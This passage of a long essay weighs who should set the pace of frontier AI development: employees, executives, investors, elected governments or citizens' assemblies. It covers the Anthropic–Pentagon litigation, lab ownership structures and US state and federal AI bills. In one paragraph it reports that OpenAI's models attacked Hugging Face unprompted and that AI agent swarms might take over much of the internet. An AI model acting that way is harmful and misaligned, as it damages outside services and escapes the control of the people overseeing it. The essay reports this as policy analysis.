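On September 25 the appeals court upheld the second designation, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

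Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

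The judges in both courts asked whether officials had stayed within their legal limits. They did not decide whether a company or the government should have the final say on autonomous weapons. Legal limits are part of the democratic case because officials get their authority from the same laws that restrict it. A secretary who could punish any refusal would have more power than voters or Congress had given the office. The Pentagon has a strong argument that Anthropic may not control what the military does, but a much weaker one that Anthropic must help.

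### Why pace is different from use

Employees who want to slow AI development can't simply rely on Anthropic's defence. Anthropic's refusal restricted only what the Pentagon could do with Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon could buy AI from other companies, which it did. If staff at all the leading labs refused to train more capable models, people who wanted those models would have nowhere to get them.

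However, the government has a weaker claim to decide the pace of AI development than to decide how its army fights. Countries have long had rules about who commands their armed forces, and Hegseth had made a definite decision that Anthropic declined to follow. No official has a comparable responsibility for how soon AI overtakes human researchers. An engineer who refuses to train a model may therefore affect many more people than Anthropic did without defying any public decision.

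The Pentagon dispute should also worry employees who hope the government will slow AI down. Elected officials may want more capable models sooner, and the officials in this dispute were willing to penalise a company that refused them. Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A lab that slowed down against the government's wishes might face the same pressure. People who support democratic control have to accept that it may speed up AI development.

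### Which public?

About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, less than 2 percent of the world's population. If the people who will live with AI should decide its pace, American voters are only a small share of those who should have a say.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defends the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He argues that a democracy cannot decide who belongs to it by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote. Existing borders are a poor guide too, since many result from old wars and accidents of history.

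The principle is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose a town votes on a dam that would flood a village outside its borders. The villagers lose their homes only if the town approves the dam, so whether they should have had a vote seems to depend on the result. But the list of voters has to be settled before the vote. Goodin concludes that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Applied consistently, it would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

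Many people take that as a reason to reject the principle. A common alternative is that only people who have to obey a law should have a vote on it. Under that rule, only Americans would have a vote on an American law that limited American labs, however much it affected people elsewhere.

AI is a strong case for Goodin's side. If a model built in California could kill people in Kenya, Kenyans have as much at stake as Californians, and they can't protect themselves by avoiding it. Some philosophers would give people more say the more a decision affects them. Under that version, Goodin's supporters could ignore foreigners' slight interest in most American laws but would still include nearly everyone when survival is at stake.

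This weakens the American government's claim to decide the pace alone, but it doesn't strengthen lab employees' claim, since they are a far smaller part of the affected public than American voters. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments wouldn't fully satisfy the principle either, because it would leave out most countries and China's citizens can't vote their leaders out.

### A citizens' assembly for the world

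A lottery could give everyone an equal chance to take part without a world election. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, have long favoured this approach. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Tang and published in September, applied the idea to the pace of development. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

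They compare the race between labs, and between countries, to what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will.

Some invented numbers show how this might work for two labs. Suppose a lab gains 4 if both slow down, 3 if it races, and nothing if it slows down while its rival races. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do so too. Now suppose it would lose 20 if it were left behind, as someone who shares Scott Bessent's fear of China might think. It would then need to be about 96 percent sure that its rival would slow down.

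Landemore and Tang want to make each side more confident about the others. Independent evaluators would check what labs were doing, and a witness trusted by every side would vouch for the result. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the labs engage them and define the limits they apply. An assembly with no stake in the race might do better.

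The remedy would fail if the race were not a stag hunt. If a lab got a payoff of 5 by racing while its rival slowed down, it would do better to race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back. An assembly would then need someone else to enforce a limit.

A worldwide lottery for 1,000 seats would on average choose about 175 people from India, 170 from China and 42 from the United States. Taiwan tried something similar on a national scale in 2024. Tang recounts that officials texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent AI-generated advertisements, then chose 447 people who together resembled the population. They talked at tables of ten, and an idea could go forward only if the person proposing it won over the other nine. Tang says that 85 percent agreed to the final package and the rest could live with it, that several parties in the legislature backed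 it, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 percent within a year.

The result was encouraging, but the subject was fairly easy because almost everyone opposes fraud. An assembly on the pace of AI would have to decide between people who fear extinction and people who are waiting for a cure. Its members would also go home to countries with very different governments. Choosing members by lottery protects an assembly from campaign donors, but it can't protect the members from their own states. The Chinese government, for example, could punish members who contradicted it.

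In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore outlines how a worldwide process might produce a general constitution for AI in three stages. First, AI systems would consult very large numbers of people and produce a draft within months. Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally together with referendums, would lead to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier text. Landemore suggests the United Nations as a natural host for the global assembly.

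Speed is an obvious problem because the third stage could take years. Landemore's fast first stage would run on the AI companies' own platforms, so companies with a large stake in the answer would collect and summarise the public's views. She admits that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values of leading AI models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries compared.

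In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) would give assemblies fewer tasks. They could decide in advance how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether those officials had acted properly. Experts would diagnose technical failures, and officials would respond to them. This division makes sense for pace, since how much risk to accept is a value judgement. Someone else would still have to decide whether a particular model exceeded the accepted level.

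Enforcement would be a problem at any speed. Landemore compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable terms for buying chips, but the governments and companies that would have to impose those penalties include some that wanted to keep racing. Even a national citizens' assembly depends on politicians' goodwill. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

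It is also unclear who could authorise a global assembly. A lottery treats everyone equally, but the people who aren't chosen never agreed to obey the members and can't vote them out. Ireland addressed this problem by leaving the final decision to voters. Its assembly on abortion recommended a change to the constitution in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. There is no worldwide referendum that could approve a global assembly's recommendations. The United Nations could give an assembly some standing, but its members are governments, many of them unelected.

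Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects institutions to be perfect from the start, but those corrections often took a century or more, and an assembly on AI might not get a second chance.

Other scholars doubt that lotteries deserve so much attention. Welp (2026) argues in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* that small deliberative groups cannot restore public trust. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute urges researchers to pay more attention to lasting democratic publics than to randomly chosen groups that meet briefly. If they are right, an assembly would do better as an adviser to parliaments than as a replacement for them.

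Lab employees could use a smaller assembly without waiting for a global one. Before a collective refusal, they could put their demand to a few hundred people chosen by lot from several countries, let both critics and supporters present evidence, and promise to go back to work if the panel rejected it. The panel could not authorise them to act for the whole world, but consulting it would come much closer to meeting Hussain's fourth condition than a vote among themselves, and would allow people outside the industry to reject the demand.

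## The case for owners and executives, and how they fare on the same tests

Executives already make most of the decisions that set the pace of AI development, and many people in business and corporate law think they should. They see a lab as a company like any other. Its owners paid for the chips and the salaries, its board answers to those owners, and its engineers agreed to follow instructions when they took the job. In their view, an engineer who dislikes the pace can tell a manager, then accept the answer or leave.

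### Why managers decide

A company owes its lenders, suppliers and staff fixed sums, and its shareholders get whatever remains, which may be nothing. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), argue that shareholders should elect the directors because they gain from every extra dollar the company makes and lose from every dollar it wastes. Shareholders in a frontier lab put up very large sums. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 flotation and the accompanying private share sale, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Investors would be unlikely to put up that much if the staff could decide a month later not to build anything.

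Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other American companies, puts a company's board in charge of its business, and the board delegates most of that work to a chief executive. Judges rarely second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in the decision. Employees accept this authority when they sign a contract, and in return they receive a salary whether or not the product succeeds.

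Defenders of managers can argue that managers are accountable even when they are unwise. Customers can take their business elsewhere, investors can sell, and courts can award damages to people the company harms. It is also clear whom to blame when one person makes the decision. If a chief executive releases a dangerous model, the board can dismiss them and a legislature can summon them. But nobody in particular has to answer for the result if six hundred engineers stop a launch and a rival with weaker safeguards takes the market.

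In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a manager who spends shareholders' money on social aims is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected officials. By that reasoning, a chief executive who delays a profitable model for humanity's sake oversteps in much the same way as engineers who refuse to train it. Friedman wanted companies to seek profit within the law and governments to change the law where it fell short.

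Anthropic has an answer to Friedman because it warned its investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered its shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anyone who bought the shares accepted that the company might give up some profit. But most of the people AI will affect are not investors, so this consent does not cover them.

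### Who controls the labs

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, two years after its staff forced the board to take Sam Altman back. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation too. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

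That is considerable power on paper, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which lessens the problem. The agreement may also be less permanent than it looks. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might go back to the attorneys general to ask for different terms if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

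Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Since the company went public, one special share held by the seven founders has carried 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, and Zinner notes that they can renew their one-year terms without limit.

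The trust chooses the people who supervise Anthropic's managers, but according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the share filing denies it any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing explicit in the prospectus requiring managers to refer the release of a dangerous model to the board. Anthropic's safety policy does send some such decisions to the board and the trust, but the company can change that policy.

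Anthropic employees other than the founders receive shares that have no financial value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. When the plan emerged in September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This gives staff some power over how the company is governed, but not a vote on when to train the next model.

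Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no comparable foundation or trust. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, so the other shareholders cannot remove him even if they all vote to.

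These arrangements weaken the argument that owners should decide because they bear the financial risk. After Anthropic's flotation, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, and neither had a vote on general matters. The founders' special share has no financial value, and Dario Amodei reportedly owned only about 2 percent of the company before the flotation. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders generally cannot affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

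Investors bought the shares anyway, as they often do. Lichtenberg reports that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Founders can therefore say that their investors agreed to let them decide, which is a better defence than saying that founders have the most to lose.

### People who never signed anything

Investors and employees can accept a board's authority by joining the company, but someone who lives downstream from its factory has not agreed to it. Easterbrook and Fischel recognise this and, like most defenders of corporate authority, rely on other laws, such as those on negligence and pollution, to protect outsiders. Whether a lab's managers may decide how much danger everyone else should face depends on how well those laws work.

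Limited liability makes this harder, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could add $50 billion to its value by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of damage. Shareholders would lose their $1 trillion in an accident, so the risk costs them about $10 billion on average, much less than the $50 billion gain. The average cost to everyone is $200 billion, four times the gain. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay for such harms beyond what they had invested, but American law has not adopted their proposal.

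Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations requires directors to consider the people their company affects, but directors owe those people no duty on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over a failure to balance the different interests, so a farmer in Kenya could not use the statute to challenge Anthropic's decisions.

Customers don't provide the missing check either, because the person who buys a more capable model gets the benefit while the danger falls mostly on others. Courts act after the harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic. Amodei himself thinks liability is not enough to ensure safety and wants regulation as well, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

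Executives can fairly reply that every business imposes some risk on outsiders, and that a haulage company doesn't ask the whole town before it sends out another lorry. For graver risks, though, most countries no longer rely on managers' judgement. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine, and an energy company needs a licence before it starts a reactor, however competent their executives may be. If the dangers of advanced AI are anywhere near as large as the labs' own leaders say, developing it should require outside approval too, as starting a reactor does.

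### Is a company a kind of government?

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson challenges corporate authority over workers. She argues that employers are governments because they can give people orders and punish them for disobeying. She calls a government private if the people under it have no say in how it runs and no right to demand reasons. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, including what they say or do outside work. Anderson compares such workplaces to small communist dictatorships, in which the government owns all the equipment and plans all the work.

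Before her work on AI, Landemore made a related case with the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras. *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016) defends an analogy between firms and states that the political scientist Robert Dahl used in the 1980s. Dahl argued that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it must also be the right way to govern a company. Ferreras has since proposed a company with two chambers, one elected by investors and one by employees. Major decisions would need a majority in both, so at an AI lab either chamber could stop a plan to speed up or slow down development.

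The standard objection is that employees can leave a job more easily than citizens can leave a country, and that this forces employers to behave reasonably. The economist Tyler Cowen makes an argument like this in a response printed in Anderson's book. Anderson replies that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

Cowen's point is strongest for AI engineers, who can change jobs easily, and Anderson's for a warehouse worker with rent to pay. But an engineer who wants to work on frontier models has only a few possible employers, all in the same race, so moving from one lab to another does little to change the pace of development.

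The public can't leave at all. By Anderson's definition, a lab that decides how much danger everyone should face looks like a private government of the whole world, though it imposes risks instead of giving orders. This supports giving the public a say. It is a much weaker argument for letting employees decide the pace, because even a perfectly democratic lab would be a small group deciding for billions of outsiders.

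### German employees on the board

German law gives employees a say in running large companies without requiring them to stop work. Under the 1976 Codetermination Act, employees of companies with more than 2,000 staff elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers and approves some major decisions. Shareholders keep a slight advantage because their side can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. When companies challenged the law, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld it in 1979, partly because shareholders still had the final say.

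Staff in all but the smallest German workplaces can also elect a works council. The council has a veto over matters such as shift patterns and the use of technology to monitor staff, but not over what the company makes.

Volkswagen's employees have more power than most workers. A special law requires two-thirds of the company's supervisory board to approve building or moving a factory, so the employees' representatives can block such a plan. An AI lab could copy this rule by requiring two-thirds of a board with a similar share of employee representatives to approve any training run above a stated size.

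Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) that giving employees a third of the board's seats did not reduce investment in German companies, though managers might fear that so much employee influence would scare off investors. They studied a 1994 reform that ended the requirement to reserve these seats for employees at some newly founded companies but kept it for older ones. If anything, the companies with employees on the board had more capital, and wages hardly differed. But a third of the seats is not a majority, and none of these companies was deciding how fast to build a technology that its own staff feared.

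Codetermination would give lab employees authorisation from outside the company, which a strike cannot, because a legislature would have decided that they should share power and how much. In 2018, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed that employees of very large US companies elect at least 40 percent of the directors, but Congress did not pass her bill.

Giving employees seats on the board would not do much for outsiders. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The representatives may not have known, but their presence didn't protect the people who breathed the fumes. Employees who share in a company's success have some of the same reasons as its owners to overlook harm to others.

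### Amodei slows his own company

Amodei has questioned his own authority more openly than most chief executives. When Anderson Cooper asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making these decisions. Three months later, he told another interviewer that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading the AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

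In September 2026, Amodei argued for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been useless because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the dangers.

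His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, with their governments' support. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

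In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he wanted the law to limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI, and to pace frontier development as a whole. He still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

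This time Anthropic also slowed itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to research more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

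The delay shows how much discretion a chief executive has. Anthropic was free to take six weeks even though, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not revolt, and Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is little evidence of what investors would tolerate over a year.

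The delay is one of the easier executive decisions to defend on the five tests. Amodei published his reasons, the delay concerned his own company's model, and he can end it whenever he likes. But his freedom to end it is also the problem. If Anthropic cut the delay to two weeks because a rival had moved ahead, the people at risk would have no more power to prevent the cut than they had to order the delay.

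### Two critics

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry can't police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also claims that everything in the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

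Karpf's best argument is that embedded evaluators would differ from the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them. The government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can punish a bank that misbehaves. An evaluator who worked in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of an Anthropic salary would sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop a huge fraud at its client Enron. Anthropic's power to redact most of METR's best evidence in November gave some support to this worry.

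Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei called on governments to require the other companies to match Anthropic's first step, and in his November essay, which Karpf had not yet seen, he proposed binding laws. He also opposed using a weak federal law to override stronger state laws. A company can benefit from a law that is good for everyone, but outsiders can infer little about whether a law is good from the company's support for it, so they need someone without shares in Anthropic to check.

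Steven Sinofsky's jibe that the labs "could just stop" implies that their leaders are asking for permission they don't need. The AI Daily Brief records another version of the jibe: "Please government, stop the very work I am doing."

Events have partly proved him right. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary. Each pause slowed only one company, however, so the objection remains that a lab that stopped alone would only fall behind. But Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's strategy of leading the industry to improve its habits also encourages everyone else to go faster.

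Sinofsky's jibe weakens the case for executive authority more than the case for a slowdown. Owners and executives say they should decide because a single chain of command makes responsibility clear. A chief executive who wants that authority therefore has to accept the blame for continuing. If the same executives say competition leaves them no real choice, nobody is responsible for the pace, and the promised benefit is lost.

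### Four candidates compared

The table scores each possible decider on the five tests, as a decider for everyone AI affects, not only for the company. A good score for conflict of interest means the decider has little private stake.

| Test | Employees | Executives | Investors | Elected governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Poor: nobody outside the lab gave them this power | Poor: boards appoint them to run a company, not to set risks for the public | Poor: they bought shares, and at some labs their votes decide nothing | Good at home, poor abroad: foreigners have no vote |
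| Accountability | Poor: the public can't remove them, and a lab can't easily replace hundreds at once | Fair: boards and courts can act, unless the executive controls the votes | Poor: they can lose only what they invested | Good at home: voters can remove them and courts can overrule them |
| Competence | Fair: they know the models well but have no special insight into politics or values | Fair: they can see all the company's evidence but share the same blind spots | Poor: most see only what the company publishes | Fair: they can hire experts and demand evidence, but often do neither |
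| Conflict of interest | Poor: many own shares in their employer | Poor: their wealth, position and reputation depend on the race | Poor: they profit if their company wins | Fair: they want military strength and a growing economy before elections |
| Reversibility | Fair: they can return to work, but the lab may have lost its lead | Fair: they can end a delay at once but can't recall a model that thieves have copied | Fair: they can refuse new money but can't undo work already paid for | Fair: a later legislature can repeal a limit, but no law can undo a catastrophe |

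These scores are judgements, and some could change. Pension funds with widely diversified holdings would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else, so their conflict of interest is smaller than that of a lab's early backers. A government whose officials hold shares in AI companies would deserve a worse score. Reversibility depends more on the decision than on who makes it, so all four get the same score on it.

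Elected governments do better mainly on authorisation and accountability. Someone who cares most about competence could still prefer executives, particularly if the government had dismissed its technical experts. The difference between employees and executives is small. Executives are somewhat easier to hold to account, except at a company like Meta, where the chief executive controls the shareholder vote.

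### "Nobody elected the executives either"

Employees who want to slow AI down often hear that nobody elected them. They can reply that nobody elected the executives either, which Amodei has conceded about himself. Some people go further and conclude that if executives have no more right than employees to set the pace, employees may set it.

A critic who accepts that Altman or Amodei may choose how much risk to impose on the world can't reject a refusal by engineers just because the engineers lack a public mandate, since the executives lack one too. The critic would need to find some other difference between executives and engineers.

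The case for owners and executives covers only part of the decision about pace. Executives have an authority within the company that employees lack, because investors and staff agreed to it and the law recognises it. That is a good reason why an engineer may not lock colleagues out of the company's computers. But people outside the company never agreed to that authority, so it doesn't justify exposing them to a catastrophe.

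Showing that executives have no right to set the pace of AI development for everyone doesn't show that employees have it. If one villager grazes sheep on the common without permission, a neighbour doesn't gain the right to plough it, because the common still belongs to the village. The right to set the pace likewise stays with the public, or perhaps with nobody yet, and employees would need a separate argument to claim it.

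A more modest and stronger argument is that two groups without a mandate may be safer than one if each can stop the other from doing something reckless. Employees who could refuse a dangerous project would then act as a check on executives without replacing them. But this check is only as good as the employees' judgement, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their leverage to bring back the chief executive.

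## Is there a public decision for employees to bypass?

Critics who say that lab employees would bypass democracy assume that a democratic process is already deciding the pace of AI development. If Congress had debated and voted on the pace, six hundred engineers who forced a different one would be overruling Congress. If no public body has taken up the issue, the engineers would have no decision to overrule, and they would meet Waheed Hussain's condition that the democratic process has not already dealt with the issue. In the United States, where most of the leading labs are, whether the government has taken it up depends on which part of government one looks at.

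### What the laws require

Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, a first for any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

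None of these laws limits how soon a company may build or release a more capable model. A lab that publishes its framework, follows it and reports its accidents may train as fast as it can. SB 53 does constrain the pace slightly, because California can fine a company that breaks its own framework. A promise to stop at some threshold is therefore legally enforceable until the company changes it, which it can do if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny amount for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

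Elected officials in two of these states considered going further, with a rule that could have delayed a dangerous model, but decided against it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. More than a hundred current and former lab employees urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI opposed it, partly because it said the bill would slow innovation, and Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the original RAISE Act in 2025, then dropped it in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

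Congress has passed nothing comparable. The broadest bipartisan bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced it in the House on July 23 and that it went to two committees. It would require safety frameworks, independent evaluation and incident reports. Unlike the state laws, it would also let the government stop a model. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the secretary of commerce could suspend or limit a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. This power would be for emergencies and would not set the general pace of development, but it would be the first of its kind given to an American official by a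 law written for AI.

The bill would also stop states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said an earlier draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. This bill would set a pace for AI development, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from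 erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance.

The November elections may change that. Democrats will control Congress from January and argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). But President Trump opposes a slowdown and can veto what they pass.

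### What the administration has said

On September 22, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked world leaders to create the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI". Less than an hour later, Trump told the same audience that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. Borenstein (2026) reports both speeches in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* and notes that Trump compared people who fear AI to people who had predicted disaster from global warming. Trump also said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

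Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already ruled out a pause because China would not join it. But the day before the UN speech, while explaining why the government would not protect the labs from lawsuits, he said, "They can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A week earlier, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had opposed any moratorium because America would lose its edge to China, but said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

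These officials refuse to order a slowdown, but that doesn't amount to ordering companies to move fast. For example, the administration's June 2026 executive order let companies choose whether the government reviews their new models, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. When officials wanted to halt two Anthropic models that month, they had to use export control law because no AI safety law existed.

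The administration has been more willing to talk to China. Bessent led discussions on safety and national security (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*), and in October he said the United States would propose a joint system for warning of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). A warning system would help after something had gone wrong, but it would not settle how soon either country builds its next model.

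All this makes it harder to argue that employees would be bypassing democracy. If engineers at one lab refuse to start a training run and their company delays it, the company has done something that Bessent, Johnson and Sacks all say it is free to do. Nobody accused Dario Amodei of overruling the president when he delayed a run at Anthropic by six weeks.

The officials could fairly answer that they were speaking to companies and expected most of them to keep going. When Johnson gave his permission, he also rejected a moratorium. If staff at every leading American lab stopped together, they would produce the moratorium he had ruled out.

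### Undecided, decided or obstructed

A government that has not slowed AI development may never have considered the matter, may have considered it and chosen speed, or may have been unable to decide because companies obstructed it. Employees would owe a different response in each case, and there is some evidence for all three.

Congress looks mostly undecided. On the day Johnson spoke, when warnings of human extinction were prominent in the news, several Republican senators said that their policy lunch had not discussed AI regulation in depth. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one about electricity bills. Members have introduced bills that would affect the pace of AI development, but neither chamber has voted on how much of their research AI companies may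 hand over to AI, or on what a lab must prove before it trains a more capable model.

President Trump has decided against slowing AI development. He revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, published a plan for faster innovation six months later, and in September 2026 rejected calls for restraint from the heads of several leading labs. Anyone who takes authorisation seriously has to give his decision some weight because he was elected.

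It is less clear that Trump weighed the danger and accepted it, because he called it a "hoax". Someone who doesn't believe a risk exists has not really judged whether it is acceptable. Still, employees should be careful with this argument, because officials often act on beliefs that experts think are wrong. If specialists could set aside any decision by saying that the decider hadn't understood it, no public decision would bind anyone. A better reason to doubt that there is a public decision is that the president is only one part of the government. Trump can decline to use his powers, but he cannot make a fast pace the law on his own.

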